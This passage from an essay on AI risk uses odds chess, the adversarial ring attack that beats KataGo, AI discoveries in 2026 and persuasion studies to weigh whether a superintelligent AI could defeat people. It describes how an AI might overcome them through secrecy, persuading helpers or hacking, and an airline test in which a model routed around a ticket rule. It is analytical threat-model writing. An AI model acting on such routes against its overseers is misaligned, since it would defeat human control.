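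The extra time is therefore worth nearly 600 rating points. Leela Chess Zero's estimate is roughly 70 rating points per point of material, which makes the time worth about eight points of material. The Jerusalem report estimates that a classical match would be even against a 2600-rated player at knight odds and a 2400-rated player at rook odds. That implies 100 rating points per point of material, so the time would be worth about six. By either estimate, an hour and a half to think is worth more than a rook and less than a queen.

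People who know these games well still misjudge how large a handicap skill can overcome. After Nakamura lost at knight odds, Kaufman suggested in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that Nakamura would be about level with Leela at either knight odds with 10+5 or rook odds with 3+2. Nakamura then played at rook odds with 3+2 and lost by five points.

Skill also changes what an extra piece is worth. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that a knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an International Master, 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece by accident anyway. In Jerusalem, no player beat Leela with an accuracy below 97% on Lichess's measure, and some lost with 90 to 92%. So the more skill or time its opponent has, the smaller the handicap Leela can overcome.

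These figures need some caution, partly because Leela's developers collected most of them. In *Queen for Knight challenge*, the programmer Christopher Whittington (2026) objected that blitz proves little because silly mistakes are too easy to make at that speed. Kaufman accepted that Leela would perform several hundred points worse in long games, but said that strong players rarely agree to those for a small prize and that cheating is harder to detect in them. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an independent analysis of Lichess games, suggests that the public record overstates Leela's strength, because players who start winning leave while those who lose keep trying, and because players match Leela's speed.

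The long games have the opposite bias, because Leela had far more time than it used. After Benjamin won the first two games of his match, the developers let Leela search 50% more positions from the fourth game on, and it won one of the last five games and drew the rest. Kaufman said the better results could be coincidence.

Leela still loses when its handicap is very large. One reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played about 15 ordinary games of chess in their life, beat Leela within about ten attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. The reader kept exchanging pieces until Leela had so few possible moves that the reader could check each one for danger.

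### A blind spot in Go

In Go, players who are weak by ordinary standards have beaten superhuman programs. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). During training, the attacking program could use a copy of KataGo to predict KataGo's responses.

The attacker first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked that trick with a rule and trained the attacker again, and it found a deeper weakness. A Go player captures stones by surrounding them. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. For most of the game KataGo rates its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring. The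 attack won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting where it plays much better than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer.

The attacker is a poor Go player. Amateurs beat it, but it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. No set of Elo ratings can describe all three results.

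One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. Without help from a computer, this researcher won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The researcher even won after giving the bot, generally the stronger player, nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that handicap would beat practically anyone.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In one, a defender and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds, and in the other, a new program used a different kind of neural network. The last column of the table covers new attacks on programs that searched 65,536 positions per move.

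| Defence | Games lost to attacks already known | Games lost to a new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | None to the original attack | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 42% |
| A different kind of neural network | 2.5% (with less search) | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. One new attack took less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the nine-round defender. It won 81% of games against that defender, but only 4% once the defender searched eight times as many positions. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power, and they think training against many more attacks might eventually work. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring, and a human beginner can learn to defend against all of them from a short explanation.

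An agent is efficient relative to people, in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, only if people cannot predict its mistakes. KataGo plays far better than any human but is not efficient in this sense, because the ring attack beats it almost every time. An agent can therefore have a very high rating and still make mistakes that a weaker player can find, as Lee Sedol's one win against AlphaGo had already hinted.

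But it took a second AI to find the ring, using about 14% of the computing power that had trained KataGo and playing against an opponent that never learned from its losses. KataGo had been public for about three years, and professionals used it to analyse their games, yet as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. People facing a more capable AI could reasonably suspect that it has a blind spot. To exploit one, they would probably have to find it beforehand, on a copy they could test as often as they liked, and hope that the AI had not fixed it since.

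Leela at queen odds and the Go attacker both win games they should lose, and both were trained against their intended opponent or an imitation of it. Knowledge of an opponent is therefore a resource, and it can outweigh a queen or nine stones. Developers and an AI trained on human writing would each know a good deal about the other.

### From the board to the world

Odds chess confirms that skill can make up for a lack of resources only up to a point, even in a game that rewards skill more than most conflicts do. It does not show how large a disadvantage an AI could overcome in a conflict with people. Stockfish without its queen still has 77% as much material as its opponent, whereas a new AI might control less than a thousandth of the resources that people control. But titotal notes that generals have often won while heavily outnumbered, so a 30% advantage in resources would not protect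 people as well as an extra queen protects an amateur.

Critics and proponents of the analogy already argue about chess's fixed rules. Chess players also see every piece and know that a game is in progress, and changing those features would change the result too. titotal's hopeful case is an AI that people discover early, while they can still send missiles at its servers. One reader objected that a superintelligence would prepare in secret, as in Bostrom's story, so finding it in time would itself be a contest of skill. Such secrecy would help the AI most, but people can also hide things, for example by making a test look like ordinary use.

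Chess pieces don't change sides, and players can gain new ones only by promoting pawns. This is why exchanges favour the side with more material. Outside chess, a cleverer side can win over some of its opponent's supporters, as Cortés did, and either side can build more of what it needs. Wearing down an opponent works less well if it can replace its losses, and delay helps whichever side is growing faster.

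The time available affects how much material skill can overcome, and this could also favor either side. If an AI that thinks thousands of times faster than people could win with a few minutes of hacking, people would be playing something like bullet chess. If its plan depended on building factories or growing bacteria, people might have months to notice and respond, which is more like the conditions in Jerusalem.

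Rematches helped the weaker side in almost every case. titotal lost dozens of games at rook odds before winning one, Xiong had a losing first day, and the Go attacker trained on an enormous number of games. In a conflict between people and a superintelligence, neither side could count on a second attempt.

Once a chess game has started, a player can only play on, agree to a draw or resign. People are not yet in a contest with a smarter-than-human AI, and if companies and governments agree, people can still change the terms by waiting or by limiting what the AI is connected to. Similarly, one of the players who lost at rook odds in Jerusalem switched to two-knight odds for the second round.

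## How many options lie beyond what people can see

Leela can start without a rook and still beat a strong player only because chess contains much better moves than strong players usually find. The room for improvement above the best human performance at a task is called *headroom*, and it limits what a superior mind can gain, however large the capability gap. Noughts and crosses has no headroom, because a careful adult already plays it perfectly. Premise 3 holds only if there is a lot of headroom in the activities that would decide a conflict, such as strategy, persuasion and hacking.

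Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom above human performance, but she calls it an open question and sorts tasks by how much they seem to have. Tasks have little headroom when people know what the best result looks like and can get close to it, as with a Rubik's cube. Fork design also has little, since she estimates that forks are already 95% as good as they can be. A machine might improve forks faster than any human designer and still never make one worth twice as much. Some very hard tasks have little headroom too, because improving past a certain point would take an unrealistic amount of resources, so she doubts that AI will forecast the weather much further ahead than people do.

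Grace expects more room to improve on human performance where people use poor methods. People can hold only a few digits in their heads, so they could perhaps have predicted before calculators existed that machines would beat them at arithmetic. She notices that she thinks about macroeconomics using her intuitions about water, and a mind with better tools for the subject might do much better.

Contests always leave room for improvement, because it always helps to be better than the opponent, but the prize does not grow as the contestants improve. Grace imagines incredible virtual prosecutors facing incredible virtual defence lawyers, with trials turning out much as before. This example is reassuring only if both sides have such lawyers.

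### Insight and exhaustive search

People can miss an option because they haven't yet seen why it is good, or because it has no explanation simple enough for them to understand. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016 looked like a mistake to human experts, but Go players have since studied it and can explain why it was good. Chess endgame tables, which computers built by checking every possible continuation from positions with only a few pieces left, contain some wins that take hundreds of moves. A grandmaster can play through such a win and find no plan in it, and there may be no explanation for its moves except that every other move fails.

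Intelligence helps far more with the first kind of option. If each step of a plan offers 20 choices, there are about ten trillion possible ten-step plans, and every further step multiplies the number by 20. A machine that can check a million times as many plans as its rival can therefore look only four or five steps further ahead. A superintelligence could find many ways to defeat people if those ways resemble AlphaGo's move, but if they resemble the endgame tables, finding most of them would take an impossible amount of computing for anyone, including a superintelligence.

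### What AI found in 2026

Several discoveries in 2026 give some idea of what human experts miss. One was a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method of proving who sent a message). HAWK was designed to withstand quantum computers, and the US standards institute NIST was considering it. Experts had reviewed it for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview then found the weakness in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

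HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain symmetry of the lattice could attack the scheme, but nobody knew whether it could be found efficiently. One copy of Claude looked into the idea and rejected it as infeasible, but a second found a way to make it work. The person supervising them was not an expert on lattices.

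The second discovery overturned two assumptions in computer science. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about *n*² steps for *n* numbers. All-pairs shortest paths asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the standard method takes about *n*³ steps for *n* points. After decades without real improvement, researchers adopted the hypothesis that no algorithm could lower either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) shows that both can be lowered, using an algorithm that Claude discovered. The algorithm adapts an old way of multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) so that it skips steps that aren't needed for the wanted parts of the answer. The two researchers had tried similar approaches with other formulas, without success.

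The third was a faster way to multiply matrices. The school method takes about *n*³ steps for two *n*-by-*n* matrices. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to 2.81 in 1969, and by the autumn of 2026 the record was 2.371177. In October an OpenAI model proved that the exponent can be brought as close to 2.25 as one likes.

People could understand these results once they had seen them, as with AlphaGo's move. Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, gave a different solution to 3SUM in about five pages. They also extended it to sums of five, seven or any larger odd number of terms, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams had left open. OpenAI's matrix proof showed only that fast methods exist, so Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, worked out an explicit one. Pass's basic trick obtains *c* + 2 products of polynomials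 from only *c* multiplications, at the price of making the polynomials slightly longer. For each whole number *c* from 2 upwards, the method gets as close as one likes to the exponent

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(*c* − 1)) / log(1 + 2/*c*)

With *c* = 2 this is 3, no better than the school method. With *c* = 10 it is 2.367, which beats the old record. As *c* grows, the value approaches 2.25.

In another case from 2026, an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* quotes the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who reviewed the model's work, on why experts had missed the refutation. Most people who worked on the problem believed, like Erdős, that the conjecture was true, so they tried to prove it. The model kept working on approaches that a person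 might have dismissed as a waste of time, and it could draw on a vast range of techniques.

A cryptographer's blog post, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), gives a similar account of the attack on HAWK, saying that it used known tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The post adds that too few people have studied the hard problems behind this type of cryptography for anyone to be sure that no good attacks remain to be found.

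Some of the room for improvement in these fields may therefore be work that people could have done but did not get round to. A very patient mind, no smarter than a brilliant person, could do all of it. A defender loses just as badly to an attacker who tries everything as to one who has an ingenious idea. But if the discoveries mainly required patience, they are weaker evidence about what a mind far above the human level could do.

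AI systems can also share human experts' prejudices about what is possible. When Anthropic asked Claude to improve on the known attacks against AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, Claude first said this was impossible. It began to find new ideas only after a researcher pointed out that models tend not to try because they expect to fail.

These successes do not show how often AI succeeds, since companies have more reason to announce solved problems than unsolved ones. Mathematics and code-breaking also suit AI because it can often check its own work. For example, anyone can run the HAWK attack and see whether it recovers the key. Where checking is harder, people verify results more slowly than AI produces them. Claude took a week to find its attack on AES, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

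People may even overlook a discovery that is in front of them. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that computer scientists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams were reading a long OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication when they noticed that a step in the middle of the proof implied an answer to a question about circuits. The question had been open since the early 1970s. OpenAI had not announced the result, and Zamir says it is unclear whether anyone there had noticed it.

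### An option can exist and still be nearly useless

A hidden option is useless to an attacker if it takes a million years to carry out. Claude's attacks on ciphers show how widely the practical value of hidden options can vary. Many ciphers repeat a scrambling step, called a round, and researchers study weakened versions with fewer rounds.

| Target | Best earlier attack | Claude's attack |
|---|---|---|
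| HAWK, smallest version | About 2⁶⁴ steps | About 2³⁸ steps |
| AES, 7 of its 10 rounds | A method that needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages | 200–800 times faster, but needs as many messages |
| LEA, 13 of its 24 rounds | 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages and 2⁸⁶ steps | Under 2³⁰ messages and under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Salsa20, Poseidon and SHA-1 | Various | Less than 10 times better |

The attack on the smallest version of HAWK takes about 67 million times less computation than the one before it. The larger versions still can't be broken in practice. The designers could have restored their strength by doubling the size of the keys, but that would have reduced HAWK's efficiency, which was its main selling point. PostQuantum.com reported that the designers withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published the attack. The AES attack is useless in practice because no attacker could get a victim to encrypt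 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, and none of the attacks threatens a system in use.

The new 3SUM method lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. Even if each step took no more computation than before, the method would save less than 2% of the work on a list of a billion numbers, and it would halve the work only for a list whose length is a 377-digit number. Its steps actually take far more computation, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the new algorithms potentially impractical. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's October results, notes that the original matrix proof gives no matrix size at which its method would beat existing ones. The Erdős result is an even smaller improvement, raising the exponent in the number of pairs by about 10⁻³⁸, according to Aaronson in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*.

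Mathematicians value these results because they settle whether something is possible at all. An AI in a conflict with people would need options that also work at a realistic size and with realistic resources. So most of the 2026 discoveries would add nothing to *n*, the number of workable unseen routes in the hidden-option sum. But a hidden option can also be devastating, as when researchers completely broke SIKE, an earlier candidate for a NIST standard, in an hour on a laptop.

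The discoveries also helped the defenders, because each unseen route that a cooperative AI reports leaves one fewer for a hostile AI to use. NIST publishes its candidates so that people can attack them before anyone relies on them, and Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the weakness in June, a month before it told the public.

### Limits that people proved and limits they assumed

In November OpenAI published a proof that no method can bring the matrix exponent below 2.25. The exponent describes how much the work of multiplying large matrices grows when their sides double in length. Computers have checked the proof in the proof language Lean.

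| Method | Exponent | Growth in work when the sides double |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 8 times |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 7 times |
| Record before October 2026 | 2.371177 | 5.17 times |
| OpenAI's limit | 2.25 | 4.76 times |
| What many researchers had expected to reach | 2 | 4 times |

A superintelligence could look for steps that take less computation or for methods that suit particular matrix sizes, but it could not improve on 4.76 for very large matrices. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was more surprised by the prospect of proving any limit above 2 than by the figure of 2.25. The proof rules out the figure of 2 that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claimed in September to have reached.

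OpenAI also found a limit on how few steps are needed for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound into its separate frequencies. The classic method takes about *N* × log *N* steps for *N* samples, and the new limit is about *N* × √(log *N*). For a million samples, log *N* is about 20 and its square root about 4.5. If we ignore differences in how long each step takes, even a perfect method would be only about four and a half times as fast as the one engineers have used for decades, so people had already found most of the possible improvement in this task.

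Until October, many researchers would have listed the 3SUM exponent as another limit. The evidence for it was that many clever people had failed to beat it. As Fischer (2026) explains in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems*, researchers had shown that if 3SUM needs about *n*² steps, then so do many problems in geometry. Those arguments are still valid, but they no longer give any reason to think the geometry problems are hard.

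Even a proof applies only under its assumptions. Mathematicians proved long ago that finding all shortest paths takes about *n*³ steps for any method restricted to adding distances and choosing the smaller of two. That proof does not cover Claude's algorithm, which converts the distances into a different kind of problem and counts triangles in a network. Similarly, the new limit on matrices covers methods that give exact answers using ordinary arithmetic, so it does not apply to a method that gives a good approximation.

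Much of the security that people would rely on against an AI rests on assumptions like the one about 3SUM. Public-key cryptography, for example, assumes that certain problems are hard, but nobody has proved that they are. No theorem limits how many ways there are to deceive a bank, either, so proponents of premise 3 are right that past failures to find a route are weak evidence that none exists. Critics can answer that disproving an assumption about 3SUM changed almost nothing in practice.

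### Predicting a chaotic world

In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until they determine the outcome. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), a report from AI Impacts, argues that this sets a physical limit on what any mind can predict, however intelligent.

A pinball machine makes a simple example. Suppose that any uncertainty about the ball's position grows fivefold at each bounce. The number of bounces someone can predict is then

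log(*D*/*d*) / log 5

where *d* is the uncertainty at the start and *D* is the largest error that still leaves a useful prediction. An observer who knew the position to within the width of an atom would be wrong by over two centimetres after 12 bounces. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only about four bounces to any forecast.

Grace describes a possible future in which AI can carry out schemes only slightly more complicated than people can, because the world is too uncertain for longer ones to work. This argument is strongest against plans that depend on a long chain of exact predictions, such as starting a war with a remark to one official whose effects must pass through 15 other people.

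But a good pinball player, who can't predict 12 bounces, still keeps the ball in play for minutes by watching it and reacting with the flippers. An AI could also adjust as events develop, or choose a plan that works however they turn out. Chaos therefore limits foresight more than it limits control. An AI would still need some way to keep acting on events, though, and people can try to deny it that.

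### Persuasion and forecasting

Persuasion matters more to the argument than matrix multiplication, because an AI without hands or money could persuade people to do physical work for it and give it money. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate online against either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had some personal details about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive than the human debater in 64.4% of the pairs that were not tied. Without those details, it had no clear advantage over people.

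On the Elo scale, a 64.4% score is a lead of about 100 points. A chess player with that lead wins more often than not but still loses often. The human debaters were also ordinary members of the public, so the result shows an AI slightly above average human performance, which is below the point where headroom starts.

A much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. Using a larger model or tailoring the message to the person made less difference. The most persuasive combination shifted opinions by about 16 points on average on a 100-point scale. The models persuaded people mainly by supplying a lot of information, and the methods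 that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

Sixteen points is a large effect for one conversation, but agreeing more strongly with a policy is very different from handing over a password. Both studies used models far weaker than the best of late 2026, so they do not show what current AI can do. They also do not account for how many people an AI could talk to. Even if an AI were no more persuasive than a good human salesman, and only one person in 10,000 would do something seriously harmful after talking to it, it would find about a hundred helpers by talking to a million people.

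Forecasting has a clearer measure. Researchers often use the *Brier score*, the average of (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the probability a forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that on its test ForecastBench, superforecasters, people with exceptional prediction records, scored 0.081 and the best AI model scored 0.101. The institute projected from the trend that AI would match superforecasters around the end of 2026.

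Even if AI matched the best human forecasters, we wouldn't know how much better anyone could get. A perfect score of zero is impossible if some events are partly a matter of luck. When an event has a true probability *p* given everything a forecaster could find out, even an ideal forecaster can expect a score of *p*(1 − *p*). If every question had an unavoidable 9% chance of a surprise, that ideal score would be about 0.082, and the superforecasters, who scored 0.081, would have no room to improve. If most surprises were avoidable, they could improve a lot. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, but AI scores could settle part of the question. If they level off just below 0.081 while the models keep improving at other things, there was probably little room to improve.

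### A gap in the airline's rules

Some hidden options don't require great persuasive skill or planning far ahead. In November 2025, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.5 described a test in which the model acts as a customer service agent for an airline. A distressed customer wants to change a flight but has a basic economy ticket, which the airline's policy does not allow agents to change. The test's designers expected a good agent to refuse. Claude noticed that the policy did allow the customer to pay for a better cabin, where tickets could be changed. It upgraded the ticket, then changed the flight. The test counted this as a failure because the designers had not thought of this solution.

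Nobody came to harm, and an experienced traveller might have found the same trick. The example matters because the people who wrote the test had the whole policy in front of them and still missed a two-step plan. People who write rules tend to consider each action separately, but the gaps often lie in combinations. With 30 permitted actions, there are 870 ways to do two different ones in order and 24,360 ways to do three. A machine can check all of these combinations, which are too many for people to check by hand. The AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 also used routes that their developers had unintentionally left open, with worse results.

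The real world has far more than 30 permitted actions, which supports premise 3. But few combinations of actions are useful. Most of the 24,360 combinations would only move a passenger to another seat. The airline could also close the gap that Claude found by adding one sentence to its policy.

### Measuring what nobody has seen

Handicaps could measure headroom in strategy, as they did in chess. Researchers could set AI systems against teams of able people in long, open-ended exercises, such as negotiations or simulated crises, and give the people more money, staff or time until the two sides were equally likely to win. The size of the handicap would show the AI's advantage. Repeating the exercise with each new model would provide the most useful evidence. Strategy would have plenty of headroom if the handicap kept growing long after AI had passed the best people, and little if the handicap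 stopped growing while the models still improved at other tasks.

A task with real stakes would measure persuasion better than a survey of opinions. The experiment would pay people to refuse a request, warn them that someone will try to change their minds, and compare AI's ability to persuade them with that of professional negotiators, fraud investigators and members of the public. Again, the trend across models would matter more than any single score.

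Researchers could also estimate how many routes people have missed, using a method that ecologists use to count fish. Two teams separately look for ways to defeat the same security system. If one finds *a* routes, the other finds *b*, and *m* of these are the same, the estimated total is

*a* × *b* / *m*

Suppose one team finds 20 routes and the other finds 15. If 10 are on both lists, the estimate is 30 routes in all, of which the teams have found 25 and missed 5. If only 3 are on both lists, the estimate is 100, of which they have found 32 and missed 68.

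The method assumes that all routes are equally easy to find. If some are hard for any human to think of, both teams will miss them and the estimate will be too low. An AI system could search the same building or network as a third team. If it found many working routes that neither team had listed, far more than the estimate allowed for, people would have direct evidence of how much they miss.

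## Which explanations change people's minds

Opinion polls from 2025 and 2026 only partly support the idea that the public does not yet believe in the danger, though people who look for a better way to explain it usually assume this.

### What people already believe

In September 2026 the research firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico about the risk that AI will destroy humanity. According to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% thought this outcome almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. The poll ran as current and former Anthropic employees were warning that AI could kill everyone, which may have raised the figures.

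Other wordings produced less alarm. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed in May and June said AI was likely to make humanity extinct. In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% of Americans saw a high risk of extinction. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* adds that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers and 65% of it eliminating many jobs.

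Concern has not risen steadily either. In 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The figure had fallen to 37% by March 2025, but YouGov (2025) found that it rose again later that year.

People who give the same answer to these questions may picture different disasters, such as a dictator using AI to make a plague or a superintelligence that nobody can stop. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of respondents concerned about a threat to human survival, but a Quinnipiac computer scientist commented that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others. None of these polls asked whether a far more capable machine would win a conflict with people, so they don't show how many people already accept premise 3.

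Poll answers about premise 1 seem to contradict each other. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults, 61% called it somewhat or very likely that "AI will continue to improve, but it will never surpass ..." (Android Central, 2025). Weeks earlier, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, polled 2,000 adults. After reading a short description of superhuman AI, 49% said they expected it within five years (*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*, 2025). Some people might call both futures "somewhat likely", but many probably have no settled view.

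More specific questions suggest that people expect little progress. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adults in the spring to compare AI with professionals at various tasks, now and in ten years.

| Task | AI is better now | AI will be better in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |

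Someone who thinks AI will be no better at running a business in 2036 than it is today has no reason to worry about a superintelligence. A chess analogy will not help much, because they doubt premise 1.

The widest gap is between believing in the danger and giving it priority. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of the voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. They made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely. Jain suggests that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives.

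Many people support restrictions when pollsters ask about them. In Politico's poll, 48% of respondents wanted to pause AI development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that month, 55% said slowing it down would be a good thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. But supporting a pause in a survey takes no effort and does not show that someone would vote or campaign for one.

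### Ten arguments and one about music

Katja Grace and Nathan Young collected the main arguments for the danger in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* and invited readers to vote on them. The list includes the second species argument and some counterarguments, including that powerful countries may control weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonised countries eventually gained independence. The people who voted had chosen to read a blog about AI risk, so their votes are a poor guide to what would persuade the public.

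Grace and Young therefore also tested the arguments on about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the procedure. Each person estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or become substantially disempowered, read one argument, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the probability again. Some people read a control text, which was introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity but said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music.

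The average estimate rose by only about 1.3 percentage points among those who read a real argument. Overall, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% kept them the same. The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human problems growing out of control, such as people using AI to develop catastrophic weapons. The second species argument ranked in the middle. The argument from expert opinion worked worst. Its text mentioned experts who put the risk at around 5%, and half the participants had started at 11% or more, so they may reasonably have lowered their estimates towards the experts' figure.

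The ranking is shaky, because 500 people divided among eleven texts is only about 45 each, and some of their answers are probably noise. The music text ranked third for being compelling but third from last for raising estimates. One participant rated an argument four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

In the first round, Grace and Young printed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. One reader suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, to find out whether people were weighing the reasons or just reacting to the last thing they read.

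### Essays, articles and a talk

Scott Alexander's blog ran a much larger experiment in 2016. About 3,600 readers each read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four were about the danger from AI, including a draft of Alexander's own FAQ, and the fifth was about whether we live in a simulation. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) reports that average concern rose by 0.5 on a scale from 1 to 10. About two-thirds of that effect remained a month later, when 2,347 people answered again. The four AI essays did not differ significantly in their effect.

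Alexander also asked about separate steps of the argument, again on a ten-point scale.

| How likely is it that... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| people invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| a superintelligent AI turns hostile? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| a hostile superintelligence defeats humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

These readers already found premise 3 easier to accept than premise 2. But they were far from typical, since 60% already knew the debate fairly well. One commenter suspected that some had raised their answers to be polite to a writer they liked.

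A live event had a bigger effect on newcomers. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, followed by a longer conversation in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people before and after. They estimated the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and by 12 points among the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

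The audience had chosen to attend and was already far more worried than most AI researchers. The study had no comparison group. People answered right after hearing one of its authors speak, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested figures of speech more carefully. They gave 718 people neutral articles about chatbots or recommendation systems. Half the articles used human terms, such as saying that nobody understands how the models "think", and the other half used phrases about mechanisms instead. The wording made little or no difference to most of the opinions they measured.

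Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe. Afterwards they had a clearly more negative view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. Results were inconclusive on the questions closest to premise 3, such as whether people might one day be unable to turn off advanced AI. For those questions, Hou and colleagues used different statements before and after the reading, which may have hidden a small change.

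Psychologists disagree about how much metaphors affect judgement. In 2011 Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky described crime in an imaginary city as either a beast or a virus, and found that readers of the beast version were more likely to favour tougher policing. Gerard Steen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014 and found no effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky then reported the effect again in 2015. Even if the effect is real, it concerns a single word in a short text, so it may not apply to a story about gorillas, which is a whole argument.

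### Four ways of explaining

The closest thing to a direct comparison of kinds of explanation is a small pilot study in *Effective AI Outreach* by Noah Wilson, an advocate of public campaigning. Wilson gave each of 100 people one of four short texts and asked how it had changed their concern and their support for regulation, on a scale from −1 (less) through 0 (no change) to 3 (much more).

| Text | Average time spent | Concern | Support for regulation |
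|---|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | 1 min 37 s | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| Mechanism: why AI might pursue harmful subgoals | 3 min 5 s | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| Analogy: Cotra's child heir | 3 min 11 s | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| Scenario: a gradual loss of control | 4 min 11 s | 1.88 | 2.04 |

The differences could easily be chance. As a rule of thumb, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, an experiment needs about

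16 / *d*²

people in each group. With 25 people per text, Wilson could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8, which would be enormous for three minutes' reading. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would take 400 per text. The scale also offered three ways to be more concerned and only one to be less, and Wilson had no control group. The scenario text opened with real mistakes by chatbots, and the mechanism text contained some too, so neither was a pure example of its kind.

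**Analogy.** Defenders of analogies value them for being concrete, and they are also short enough to repeat in conversation. But listeners may take more from the comparison than the speaker intended, which was Barnett's complaint about the chimpanzee analogy. Someone who remembers only the chimpanzee may believe that AI has instincts, or that it will attack once it matures. There is little evidence that analogies persuade people. Cotra's child heir analogy came third of four in Wilson's test, and the second species argument did only moderately well in the AI Impacts survey. Neither study compared the same argument with and without its analogy.

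A **step-by-step mechanism** takes the listener through the reasoning in order, as Russell does with the off switch. Defenders like it because a listener can dispute each step separately. One blogger adds that every premise should be more plausible than the conclusion. He would start with abilities people already grant to computers, such as speed, memory and planning, and leave out microscopic robots and perfect manipulation.

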